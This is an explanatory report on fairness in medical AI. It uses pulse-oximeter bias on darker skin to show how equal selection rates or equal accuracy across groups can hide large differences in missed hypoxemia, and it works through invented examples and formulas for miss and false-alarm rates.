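# Equal selection rates, equal accuracy and fairness in medical AI: the case of blood-oxygen monitoring

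## How blood oxygen is estimated and how an alarm can be wrong

Researchers who study fairness in medical AI examine whether automated tools that diagnose patients or warn of danger work equally well for different groups. They usually compute a statistic for each group and compare the results. Two of the simplest statistics are the share of a group that the tool flags and the share that it classifies correctly. Both can be equal across groups even when the tool misses far more sick people in one of them.

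A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. It misses low oxygen more often in people with darker skin. This problem is well documented, and *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of pigment-related errors back to at least 1987. The problem now matters for AI too, because some models estimate oxygen from the same kind of light signal and others take the oximeter's reading as an input.

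### From light to a percentage

Blood carries nearly all its oxygen on hemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells. Arterial oxygen saturation, or SaO2, is the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that holds oxygen:

SaO2 = oxygenated hemoglobin ÷ (oxygenated + deoxygenated hemoglobin)

To measure arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2), clinicians draw blood from an artery and run the sample through a co-oximeter, a laboratory instrument that measures different forms of hemoglobin. Researchers treat the result as the reference value. Low blood oxygen is called hypoxemia, and the SaO2 cut-off used to define it varies between studies, with examples including 88%, 90% and 92%. A blood sample shows SaO2 at a single moment, so for continuous monitoring clinicians rely on the pulse oximeter's estimate, called SpO2.

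*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) explains how a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen. The clip shines red light (about 660 nanometers) and near-infrared light (about 940 nanometers) into the finger. Deoxygenated hemoglobin absorbs much more of the red light than oxygenated hemoglobin does, and somewhat less of the near-infrared. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light reaching the detector dips and recovers with the pulse. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb a roughly constant amount. The pulsing part of the signal (AC) therefore comes from arterial blood, but it makes up only 2–5% of the total absorption, and the rest is steady (DC).

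For each color the device divides the pulsing part by the steady part, which cancels out the brightness of the lamp and most of the light lost in the surrounding tissue. It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get the "ratio of ratios", R:

R = (AC red ÷ DC red) ÷ (AC infrared ÷ DC infrared)

If the red light pulses by 2% of its steady level and the infrared by 2.5%, the ratio R is 0.8. When oxygen falls, arterial blood absorbs more red light, so the red pulse grows and R goes up.

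Turning R into a percentage is harder. The physics yields a formula, but the formula contains the lengths of the paths that the red and the infrared light take through the finger, and the oximeter has no way to measure them. Manufacturers get round this with a calibration curve fitted on volunteers. In the standard kind of laboratory study, which Pologe and colleagues describe, each volunteer has a catheter in the artery at the wrist and breathes air with more and more nitrogen in it, so that saturation drops in steps. At every step the researchers note the oximeter's output and draw blood for the co-oximeter. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write the resulting curve as a straight line, with two fitted constants:

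SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

A single curve is then used for every patient. This works only if a given R corresponds to the same saturation in everyone, but Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of people in the usual calibration sample are light-skinned.

### How melanin shifts the reading and adds noise

Dividing AC by DC does not remove the effect of melanin, the main skin pigment, even though melanin does not pulse. Benner and colleagues and Pologe and colleagues both attribute this to the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in commercial oximeters, each of which emits a band of wavelengths tens of nanometers wide. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in the band, so the light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength than the manufacturer intended. Around 660 nanometers, absorption by deoxygenated hemoglobin drops steeply as wavelength increases, so this shift shrinks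 the red pulse, R falls and SpO2 comes out too high. Since the effect works through deoxygenated hemoglobin, it grows as the patient's oxygen drops.

Cao, Mehta and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Scaling of Algorithmic Bias in Pulse Oximetry with Signal-to-Noise Ratio* that a change of about 0.03 in R moves SpO2 by one percentage point, so even a small error in R can make the reading wrong.

Pologe and colleagues tested the lamp explanation in the laboratory. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and placed a glass plate between the finger and the sensor. The plate was either clear or coated with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs short wavelengths more strongly. The polish shifted the center of the red LED's band by about 7 nanometers. A conventional oximeter then gave falsely high readings, and the error grew at lower saturations. A prototype with lasers, whose red light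 spans less than one nanometer, showed no such shift. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the prototype. The experiment shows that a color shift is enough to produce the error, but because it used nail polish on glass instead of living skin, it doesn't show how much of the error in patients comes from that shift.

Another cause, according to Al-Halawani and colleagues, is that skin with more melanin also scatters light differently, which would change the path lengths that the calibration curve treats as fixed. The remedy depends on the explanation, since lasers would correct a color shift but might do little about scattering. Benner and colleagues argue that calibrating on more dark-skinned volunteers would not fully solve the problem either, because a curve fitted mostly to dark skin would give readings that are too low in people with light skin and so cause more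 false alarms among them.

Melanin also weakens the signal. Darker skin absorbs more light, so less reaches the detector and the pulse is harder to distinguish from the sensor's random noise, which makes readings vary more widely around their average. Benner and colleagues add that melanin is unevenly distributed in the skin, so a slight movement of the clip sends the light through a different amount of it and changes the reading.

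Noise can also shift the average reading. An oximeter of the classic design measures the height of the pulse from the highest and lowest values in a stretch of signal. Noise makes the highest value a little higher and the lowest a little lower, so the pulse looks taller than it is. Cao and colleagues show mathematically that this exaggeration largely cancels out of R when both colors are equally noisy relative to their pulses. Otherwise, extra noise in the red raises R and lowers the reading, and extra noise in the infrared does the opposite. Their simulations, which added artificial noise to a recording from one healthy person's finger, agreed with the theory. They also say it is hard to know in advance which color will be noisier. This kind of noise therefore cannot by itself explain why oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin.

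### Where AI comes in

A conventional oximeter converts R to SpO2 using a fixed table. Researchers now train models to do this conversion, often for devices with poorer signals than a hospital clip. *Rapid Adaptation of SpO2 Estimation to Wearable Devices via Transfer Learning* (2025) takes a model trained on one kind of recording and adapts it to wearables that sample the signal less often. Watches detect light reflected from the skin instead of light sent through a finger. *Monte Carlo Simulation of the Effect of Melanin Concentration on Light–Tissue Interactions* describes reflected-light readings as especially sensitive to melanin, because more of the signal comes from the outer layers of skin that contain the pigment.

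Cameras can estimate blood oxygen without touching the patient. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025) uses a formula to estimate saturation from the average red and green values of a face on video. In 60 recordings of ten people, its estimates differed from a pulse oximeter's by 1.29 percentage points on average. However, saturation hardly changed within any one recording, so it's unclear whether the estimates would follow a fall in a patient's oxygen (the correlation within recordings was −0.03). Between recordings, whose average saturation ranged from 92.3% to 99.0%, the estimates followed the oximeter loosely, with a correlation of 0.41. Skin tone doesn't necessarily affect camera models the way it affects clip-on oximeters. In *Camera Measurement of Blood Oxygen Saturation* (2025), the average error on one dataset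 was smallest for the darkest skin, at 1.13 points, compared with 1.49 for intermediate tones.

An alarm rule turns an estimate into a yes or a no, however the estimate was produced. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, consider a clinician who sees a single estimate above a treatment limit, without its uncertainty. If the true value is as likely to lie below the estimate as above it, the clinician can conclude only that the limit has probably been passed, with a probability between one half and one. That assumption fails for a patient whose readings run high, because the true value is more likely to lie below the estimate, so the clinician cannot draw even that conclusion from the estimate alone.

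SpO2 also feeds into scores that combine several vital signs, such as NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score used in British hospitals. On the main NEWS2 scale, according to *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, an SpO2 of 91% or less adds three points, 92–93% adds two, 94–95% adds one, and 96% or more adds none. A higher total calls for more frequent checks or a visit from a critical care team. If a patient's SpO2 should read 91% but reads 94%, the score is two points too low, and staff can't detect the error from the total.

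The same problem affects machine-learning models that use SpO2, and they may also learn the pattern in the errors. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), researchers trained models to predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The models' AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 with saturation from a pulse oximeter and 0.60 with saturation from an arterial line.

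### How a reading becomes a decision

*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) observes that treatment decisions often depend on fixed SpO2 thresholds. In England's home-monitoring scheme for COVID-19, for example, the National Health Service lent oximeters from November 2020 to people with symptoms who were 65 or older or otherwise at high risk, and asked them to take three readings a day. NHS England's *Self-monitoring COVID-19 diary* (2022) told them that a reading of 95% or more was fine. At 93% or 94%, they were to repeat the reading within an hour and then phone the 111 advice line. At 92% or less, they were to repeat it at once and, if it was still 92% or less, go to an emergency department within the hour or call an ambulance.

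Only three points separate "fine" from "emergency" in the diary. According to NHS England's *FAQs* on the scheme, manufacturers state that the devices are accurate to within 2–3%. If someone's true saturation is 91%, the diary advises a phone call when the device reads three points too high, and carrying on as normal when it reads four points too high.

NHS England's *COVID-19 guidance note* (2022) acknowledged that skin color could make small differences to readings, and recommended that patients record a baseline and compare later readings with it. This comparison removes the error only if the error is the same at every saturation. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of the scheme's oximeters on 903 intensive-care patients and found that all five tended to read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones.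 With such a device, comparing a reading with the baseline understates how far a patient's oxygen has fallen.

### Measuring skin tone

To compare groups, researchers first have to sort patients by skin tone, and the methods differ in quality. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dates from 1975, has six types (I to VI) and originally described how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, without a color chart. The Monk scale has ten shades and aims to cover a wider range of skin tones. Both rely on a person to judge skin tone by eye. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three people rated photographs of 90 hospital patients. Each rater was consistent from one viewing to the next, but agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.64 on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also favored the middle of both scales, while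 patients describing themselves chose the ends more often.

The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the eye with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures the light reflected from the skin. It uses two of the resulting numbers, lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*), in degrees

Skin with L* of 65 and b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°, and skin with L* of 35 and the same b* has an ITA of −45°. Martin and colleagues, who measured the back of the hand, class 41° to 55° as light and anything under −30° as dark, with intermediate, tan and brown in between. Cu and colleagues caution that ITA too is an imperfect guide to skin tone. It also has to be measured on the patient with an instrument, so studies of old hospital records can't use it.

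Those records seldom include skin tone in any form, so many researchers have used race instead. Of the 23 oximetry studies that Singh (2024) pooled in *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, 13 classified patients by race, three by ethnicity, three by both and only four by skin tone. Race is a poor substitute because it cannot capture the variation in skin tone within each racial group (Hao, Matos and colleagues, 2026, *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial*). A category such as "Black" or "Asian" groups people with quite different amounts of melanin, which will tend to make a difference caused by melanin harder to detect. Race may also be associated with differences in illness and care that are unrelated to optics.

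### Counting right and wrong alarms

An alarm can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose that 1,000 people use a home oximeter, that hypoxemia means an SaO2 of 92% or less, and that the alarm goes off at an SpO2 of 94% or less. The counts below are invented.

| | Hypoxemia | No hypoxemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (correct alarms) | 90 (false alarms) | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 (missed cases) | 810 (correctly left alone) | 830 |
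| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the condition: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The selection rate is the share that the system flags, rightly or wrongly: 170 of 1,000, or 17%.
- Accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly: 80 plus 810 of 1,000, or 89%.
- The miss rate is the share of people with hypoxemia who get no alarm: 20 of 100, or 20%. Medical papers often give its complement, sensitivity, which here is 80%.
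- The false alarm rate is the share of people without hypoxemia who get an alarm: 90 of 900, or 10%.

The false alarm rate is the share of people without hypoxemia for whom the alarm sounds, which here is 10%. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 53% (90 of 170). Both count the same 90 false alarms, but the first divides them by the number of people without hypoxemia and the second by the number of alarms. The other rates also differ in their denominators. Selection rate and accuracy divide by everyone in the group, most of whom do not have hypoxemia, while the miss rate divides only by the people who do.

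## What equal selection rates and equal accuracy leave unmeasured

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires a system to flag the same share of every group. If an oximeter alarm goes off for 12% of patients with light skin, it should also go off for 12% of patients with dark skin. Accuracy parity requires the system to classify the same share of every group correctly. If a device gives a number instead of an alarm, the equivalent is equal average error across groups.

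People often describe the oximeter problem in terms of accuracy. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, for instance, illustrates AI bias with an oximetry algorithm that is systematically less accurate on darker skin.

### Why compare selection rates

Comparing selection rates is practical because it needs no ground truth. To calculate a miss rate, researchers must know which patients had hypoxemia. That requires an arterial blood sample, which someone using an oximeter at home doesn't have. A selection rate requires only a list of alarms and each patient's group.

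Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity. All three work at the research center of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, and their Dutch examples include an inquiry into checks on students who received government grants and a study of how far minorities are overrepresented in the criminal justice system. Dutch practitioners often check whether a group's share of the people flagged matches its share of the population, which Bargh and colleagues prove is equivalent to demographic parity. If group B makes up a quarter of the patients and accounts for a quarter of the alarms, the alarm goes off at the same rate for group B as for everyone else.

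Comparing selection rates also avoids the problem of proxies. Deleting race from a model's inputs does little if the other inputs reveal it, as vital signs partly did in *Bias in vital signs?*. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call such inputs redundant encodings in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and credit demographic parity with neutralizing them. Selection rates show any difference in how often the model flags each group, however it makes its decisions. If the rates are equal, knowing that the model flagged someone gives no information about that person's group.

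*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy. The best-known medical example is a widely used risk score that steered Black patients away from extra care. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the developers had trained it to predict spending on health care, which was low for groups with poor access to care, however ill they were. An audit that treated spending as the true outcome could have found the score accurate. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use the recorded outcome.

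Comparing selection rates might not have exposed the fault either, and two proposals for auditing clinical models disagree about this. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest that the comparison would flag a score built on spending. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that standard parity checks could not have caught the fault in this score. Which is right depends on how ill the two groups were. If Black patients were sicker on average, a score that understated their needs could still have selected the same share of Black and white patients, and the comparison would have missed the fault.

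### The two formulas

Let p be a group's base rate, m its miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Some alarms are for people with hypoxemia whom the monitor catches, and they make up a share p(1 − m) of the group. The rest are for people without hypoxemia, a share (1 − p)f. Adding them gives the selection rate:

s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Accuracy also counts the people whom the monitor catches, but adds the people without hypoxemia whom it rightly leaves alone:

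a = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

In the earlier example of 1,000 home users, p was 10%, m was 20% and f was 10%. The formulas give s = 0.08 + 0.09 = 17% and a = 0.08 + 0.81 = 89%, as before.

A higher miss rate lowers both the selection rate s and the accuracy a, while a higher false alarm rate raises s but lowers a. So a monitor that misses more cases in one group can maintain its selection rate there by giving more false alarms, or its accuracy by giving fewer. The table shows three invented monitors, each used on 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B.

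| | Equal alarms: A | Equal alarms: B | Equal accuracy: A | Equal accuracy: B | Both equal: A | Both equal: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with hypoxemia | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Caught | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Missed | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 30 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 12% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
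| Miss rate | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 3.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0% |

### Equal alarms

The "equal alarms" monitor goes off for 120 patients in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. In group A, 90 of those patients have hypoxemia. In group B, only 60 do, and the monitor misses another 40 patients who have it. Compared with group A, the monitor misses 30 more patients with hypoxemia in group B but also gives 30 more false alarms, so the total number of alarms is the same.

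The oximeters Martin and colleagues tested erred in both directions. High readings at low saturations hide real cases, and low readings at high saturations can set off false alarms. If both errors were larger in one group, the total number of alarms in that group might hardly change.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro make the same objection about admissions and loans. Demographic parity allows an institution to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen without ill intent when developers have little training data from one group. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which an organization picks unqualified members of a minority so that it can use their failure to justify excluding the group later. They also point out that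 parity for a whole group doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets. An alarm could go off equally often for light-skinned and dark-skinned patients overall, but much less often for dark-skinned women.

Nor does a high selection rate mean that a system is finding the people who need help. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, on 38,455 hospitalizations. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. An alarm that went off at random in 18% of hospitalizations would have caught about 18% of the cases, and this model caught 33%. (The vendor has since revised it.)

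In the invented example, accuracy is 96% for one group and 90% for the other, so comparing accuracy would at least have hinted at the problem. But the six-point difference is small compared with the 30-point difference in miss rates, which are 10% and 40%.

### Equal accuracy

The "equal accuracy" monitor makes 60 mistakes in each group. It misses 10 cases and gives 50 false alarms in group A, and it misses 40 cases and gives 20 false alarms in group B. This monitor is unbiased if AI bias means lower accuracy in one group.

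Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, even when one kind does more harm. Roy and colleagues compare the two kinds of mistake for a sepsis alarm. A false alarm leads to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics, and staff who get a great many of them learn to ignore alerts. A missed case delays treatment, and in septic shock each additional hour before effective antimicrobial treatment is associated with a fall in survival of roughly 7.6%. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* likewise treats a missed disease as more harmful than a false alarm in screening and triage, and so compares miss rates when looking for underdiagnosis. The same applies to hypoxemia, where a false alarm usually leads to another reading or a phone call, while a missed case may leave someone at home who should be in hospital.

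Here the selection rates do differ, at 14% and 8%, but an operator who wanted only to pass a parity test could easily make them match exactly. The operator could add 60 alarms to group B's 80, for patients chosen at random from the 920 whom the monitor had not flagged. Only 40 of those 920 have hypoxemia, so the additional alarms would catch two or three of them and disturb about 57 people unnecessarily. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that demographic parity is particularly easy to game in this way.

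### Passing both tests

Requiring both accuracy parity and demographic parity rules out the "equal alarms" monitor, which fails the first, and the "equal accuracy" monitor, which fails the second. The "both equal" monitor meets both requirements, with 120 alarms and 96% accuracy in each group, but it misses 10 patients in group A and 40 in group B.

What has changed is the base rate, which is 10% in group A and 16% in group B. The formulas show why this matters. Adding them removes the false alarm rate:

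s + a = 2p(1 − m) + (1 − p)

Solving for the share of cases that the monitor catches gives

1 − m = 1/2 + (s + a − 1) ÷ (2p)

Subtracting a from s removes the miss rate instead, and leads to

f = 1/2 + (s − a) ÷ (2(1 − p))

The selection rate s, accuracy a and base rate p together determine the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f. So if two groups have the same base rate and exactly the same selection rate and accuracy, they also have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate, which is the stricter criterion that Hardt and colleagues named equalized odds.

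When the base rates differ, the same formulas allow both error rates to be equal across the groups only if s and a are both 50%. Such a monitor catches half of the people with hypoxemia and flags half of the people without it, as a coin toss would. With s = 0.12 and a = 0.96, the monitor catches 1/2 + 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 90% of cases in group A and 1/2 + 0.08 ÷ 0.32 = 75% in group B. As long as the monitor catches more than half of the cases, the group with the higher base rate has the higher miss rate.

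Suppose the number of patients with hypoxemia in group B rises, while the group's size, its number of alarms and its number of mistakes stay the same. Each additional case the monitor detects must then replace a false alarm. Since the total number of mistakes is fixed, there must also be one more missed case for each false alarm removed. The monitor therefore detects one of every two additional cases and misses the other. Group B has 60 more patients with hypoxemia than group A, so it has 30 more missed cases and 30 fewer false alarms.

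Base rates in medicine often differ by more than this. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) used a set of chest X-rays in which 28.5% of patients aged 40 or under had pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, compared with 45.6% of those over 60. By the formula, a classifier that flagged 40% of each age group and was right for 85% of each would miss 6% of the effusions in the younger patients and 23% of those in the older ones.

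An auditor who has no ground truth doesn't know the base rates either. Bargh and colleagues therefore urge people who rely on demographic parity to look into base rates first, or at least estimate whether they are likely to differ between groups.

### What a tolerance lets through

In practice, tests of parity seldom require exactly equal selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, an informal guideline from US employment practice, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the rule as demographic parity with some leeway. They note that the web demonstration of AIF360, a toolkit for auditing models, counts a model as achieving parity if it satisfies the rule.

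If selection rates and accuracy only have to be roughly equal, miss rates can differ widely even when base rates are equal. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have hypoxemia. In group A the alarm goes off for 80 patients and catches 45 of the 50. In group B it goes off for 70 and catches 30. The selection rates are 8% and 7%, a ratio of 0.875, which passes the four-fifths rule. Accuracy is also close, at 96% in group A (5 missed cases and 35 false alarms) and 94% in group B (20 missed cases and 40 false alarms). However, the miss rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B.

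At equal base rates, the gap in the share of cases caught follows from the same formula:

gap in share caught = (gap in s + gap in a) ÷ (2p)

In this example, the gaps are one point in selection rate and two points in accuracy, and p is 5%, so the result is 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 points. At that base rate, each point of difference in selection rate or accuracy can mean ten points of difference in the share of cases caught, and at a base rate of 1% it can mean fifty. The rarer hypoxemia is among the people using a monitor, the more the share of missed cases can differ between groups with similar selection rates and accuracy.

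Requiring exactly equal accuracy would help, but not enough. If the alarm went off for 64 patients in group B, the fewest that the four-fifths rule allows, and accuracy stayed at 96%, the monitor would miss 13 of the group's 50 cases, or 26%, compared with 10% in group A.

### Why demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds

It might seem safer to require equal selection rates and equal error rates together. When base rates differ, no useful monitor can meet that requirement. To see why, rearrange the formula for the selection rate:

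s = f + p(1 − m − f)

Now suppose that groups A and B have the same m and the same f, as equalized odds requires. The difference between their selection rates is then

s(A) − s(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (1 − m − f)

The selection rates are equal only if one of the two factors is zero, which means that either the base rates are the same or 1 − m equals f. If 1 − m equals f, the alarm goes off just as often for people without hypoxemia as for people with it, so it carries no information about their oxygen. Bargh and colleagues prove this result and conclude that when base rates are unequal, only random selection satisfies both criteria.

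They illustrate it with an invented bank that screens mortgage applicants, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. A classifier that accepts 70% of the reliable payers and 30% of the unreliable ones in each group accepts 43% of experienced workers but 34% of young workers, so it fails demographic parity. Another classifier accepts 35% of each group and 30% of the unreliable payers in each. However, it accepts 45% of the reliable payers among experienced workers and 80% among young workers. The classifier that satisfies every criterion accepts 30% of all applicants, whether or not they would repay.

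Because of this conflict, a monitor that detects hypoxemia equally well in both groups can fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose that in the groups with 100 and 160 cases of hypoxemia, the monitor has group A's error rates for everyone, so that it misses 10% of cases and flags one in thirty of the people without hypoxemia. The alarm still goes off for 120 patients in group A. In group B it goes off for 172, of whom 144 have hypoxemia. The ratio of selection rates is 0.70, below the 0.8 that the rule requires. The "both equal" monitor passes with a ratio of 1, although it misses 25% of cases in group B.

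A monitor that never made a mistake would do even worse on the rule, with 100 alarms in one group and 160 in the other, a ratio of 0.625. Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, which is hard to call discriminatory. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor.

Equalizing the perfect monitor's alarm rates would mean silencing 60 correct alarms in group B, adding 60 false ones in group A, or doing some of each. The monitor would make at least 60 mistakes in total, the difference between the two groups' numbers of cases. Such changes may help nobody. Franco and colleagues observe that a gap between groups can shrink because the worse-served group improves or because the better-served one deteriorates, and that a measure of the gap can't distinguish the two. They trained image classifiers (some of them simulated quantum models)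 with several methods meant to reduce such gaps, and found that several of the versions with the smallest gaps had lost too much overall performance to be clinically acceptable. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

The conflict applies to risk scores as a whole, not only to a single alarm threshold. Smola and Smola (2026) give a short proof of this in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If base rates differ, a score has no predictive value when both groups have the same score distribution overall, among patients with the condition, and among patients without it. The paper also proves that passing a finite list of fairness criteria never certifies a model as fair, even when base rates are equal, because the groups can still differ in some respect that none of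 the criteria measures. For example, a monitor could miss 10% of cases in both groups, while the missed patients in one group had much lower oxygen levels than those in the other.

That theorem relies on a definition of unfairness so broad that any difference between the groups' data counts. But older patients have more pleural effusions, and a model that reflects this isn't unfair to them. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but checking the errors that harm patients most is still worthwhile.

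### When demographic parity makes sense in medicine

Equal selection rates are usually the wrong aim when groups differ in what they need. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men, so a good test should flag more women. Groups can also differ in what they want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) considers systems that stand in for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Demographic parity could push such a system toward recommending do-not-resuscitate orders equally often for every racial group, even if the groups' preferences differed.

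A defender of demographic parity could reply that base rates often differ because of injustice, and that a fair system shouldn't take them as given. Hertweck and colleagues test this reply with a thought experiment. Poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children have a severe congenital disorder. A perfectly accurate test shows which fetuses will develop it. Treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with occasional migraines.

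The disadvantaged group would receive the treatment more often, which violates demographic parity. Equalizing the rates would mean withholding the treatment from a child who needs it or giving migraines to a child who doesn't need it. No child would be better off, so Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has a claim to equal rates, even though the difference in base rates is unjust. Their argument is convincing for a perfect test. With an imperfect one, some patients will suffer from its mistakes, and someone still has to decide how to share those mistakes between the groups. That decision is about error rates, and equal selection rates don't settle it.

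The same paper also offers an example in favor of demographic parity. After a flood, rescue drones save the most lives by going to the crowded city, where most members of one group live, and neglecting the suburbs, where most members of the other group live. A person in the city might be ten times as likely to be rescued as a person in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues argue that both groups should have similar chances, though they accept that planners would have to weigh this against the number of lives saved.

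The flood differs from the congenital disorder because everyone stranded needs rescue. The base rate is therefore 100% in both groups, and the formula for the selection rate reduces to s = 1 − m, so selection rates are equal whenever miss rates are equal, and vice versa. Kidney transplants are a similar case, which *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* uses as an example of care that a fair model should allocate in proportion to the size of each patient group. If everyone on a waiting list needs a kidney, it is reasonable to compare the share of each group that receives one, at least if the patients' needs are equally urgent and they are equally likely to benefit.

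When people's needs vary, one can compare selection rates among people with similar needs. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls this conditional statistical parity. It would suit the lending of home oximeters during the pandemic. Among people aged 65 or older with COVID-19 symptoms, a similar share of each ethnic group should receive a device, and any large difference would need explaining. Once people have the devices, the alarms should depend on their oxygen levels.

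Unequal alarm rates can still suggest that something is wrong with the measurement. Hertweck and colleagues examine a rule, drawn from earlier work, that recommends demographic parity when a measurement distorts the differences between groups and the groups are actually equal. Oximetry meets the first condition, because the reading depends on skin tone as well as on SaO2. Whether it meets the second depends on the patients. If light-skinned and dark-skinned patients on the same ward had similar illnesses and similar true saturations, a lower alarm rate among the dark-skinned patients would be good evidence that the monitor was missing cases, and would justify taking blood samples to check. Adjusting the alarm until the rates matched would be a poor substitute, because equal rates don't show that the alarm is going off for the right patients.

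Some medical audits use demographic parity in roughly this way. Franco and colleagues report it as a supplementary indicator because true disease rates differ between their age groups. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, an audit of models that detect a heart disease called transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, reports demographic parity as one of three fairness measures. Ethnic and racial minorities in the United States face disparities in diagnosis of this disease. If doctors have missed it more often in some groups, the recorded diagnoses understate those groups' base rates, and error rates calculated from them will also be wrong.

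Selection rates also matter because staff can respond to only so many alarms. Roy and colleagues recommend judging a sepsis alarm by its miss rate in each group at a fixed alarm rate. They base this recommendation on a comparison of the harms, not on an experiment, and their own experiments use synthetic data. Fixing the alarm rate keeps the workload manageable and stops a developer from lowering the miss rate simply by flagging more people. At 120 alarms in each group, the "equal alarms" monitor misses 10 patients in one group and 40 in the other.

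## Small average errors and large differences in missed low oxygen

So far in this report, a monitor has either sounded an alarm or not. A pulse oximeter gives a percentage, and researchers usually judge it by its average error, measured against SaO2. Two groups can have almost the same average error while the oximeter misses hypoxemia far more often in one of them, because an error of two percentage points matters a great deal at an SaO2 of 91% but rarely does at 98%.

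### Bias, precision and ARMS

The error of a single reading is SpO2 minus SaO2. Oximetry studies summarize many such errors with these figures:

- Bias is the average error. It is positive when the device reads too high.
- Precision is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around the bias. Confusingly, a larger figure means a less precise device, so "spread" is a clearer name.
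- ARMS, or accuracy root mean square, is the square root of the average squared error.

Suppose four readings have errors of +3, +1, +1 and −1 points. The bias is +1. The errors differ from the bias by +2, 0, 0 and −2, and the squares of those differences average 2, so the spread is √2, or 1.41. The squares of the errors themselves are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3, so ARMS is √3, or 1.73. The 3 is the squared bias (1) plus the squared spread (2), and this relationship always holds:

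ARMS² = bias² + spread²

This follows from writing each error as the bias b plus a remainder d. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². The remainders average zero, so the middle term also averages zero. The average squared error is therefore b² plus the average of d², which is the squared spread.

Squaring also removes the sign of each error. A device with errors of −3, −1, −1 and +1 has the same ARMS of 1.73, although it tends to read too low. Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ* says that ARMS can't show whether a device reads high or low, and recommends calling it a measure of performance instead of accuracy.

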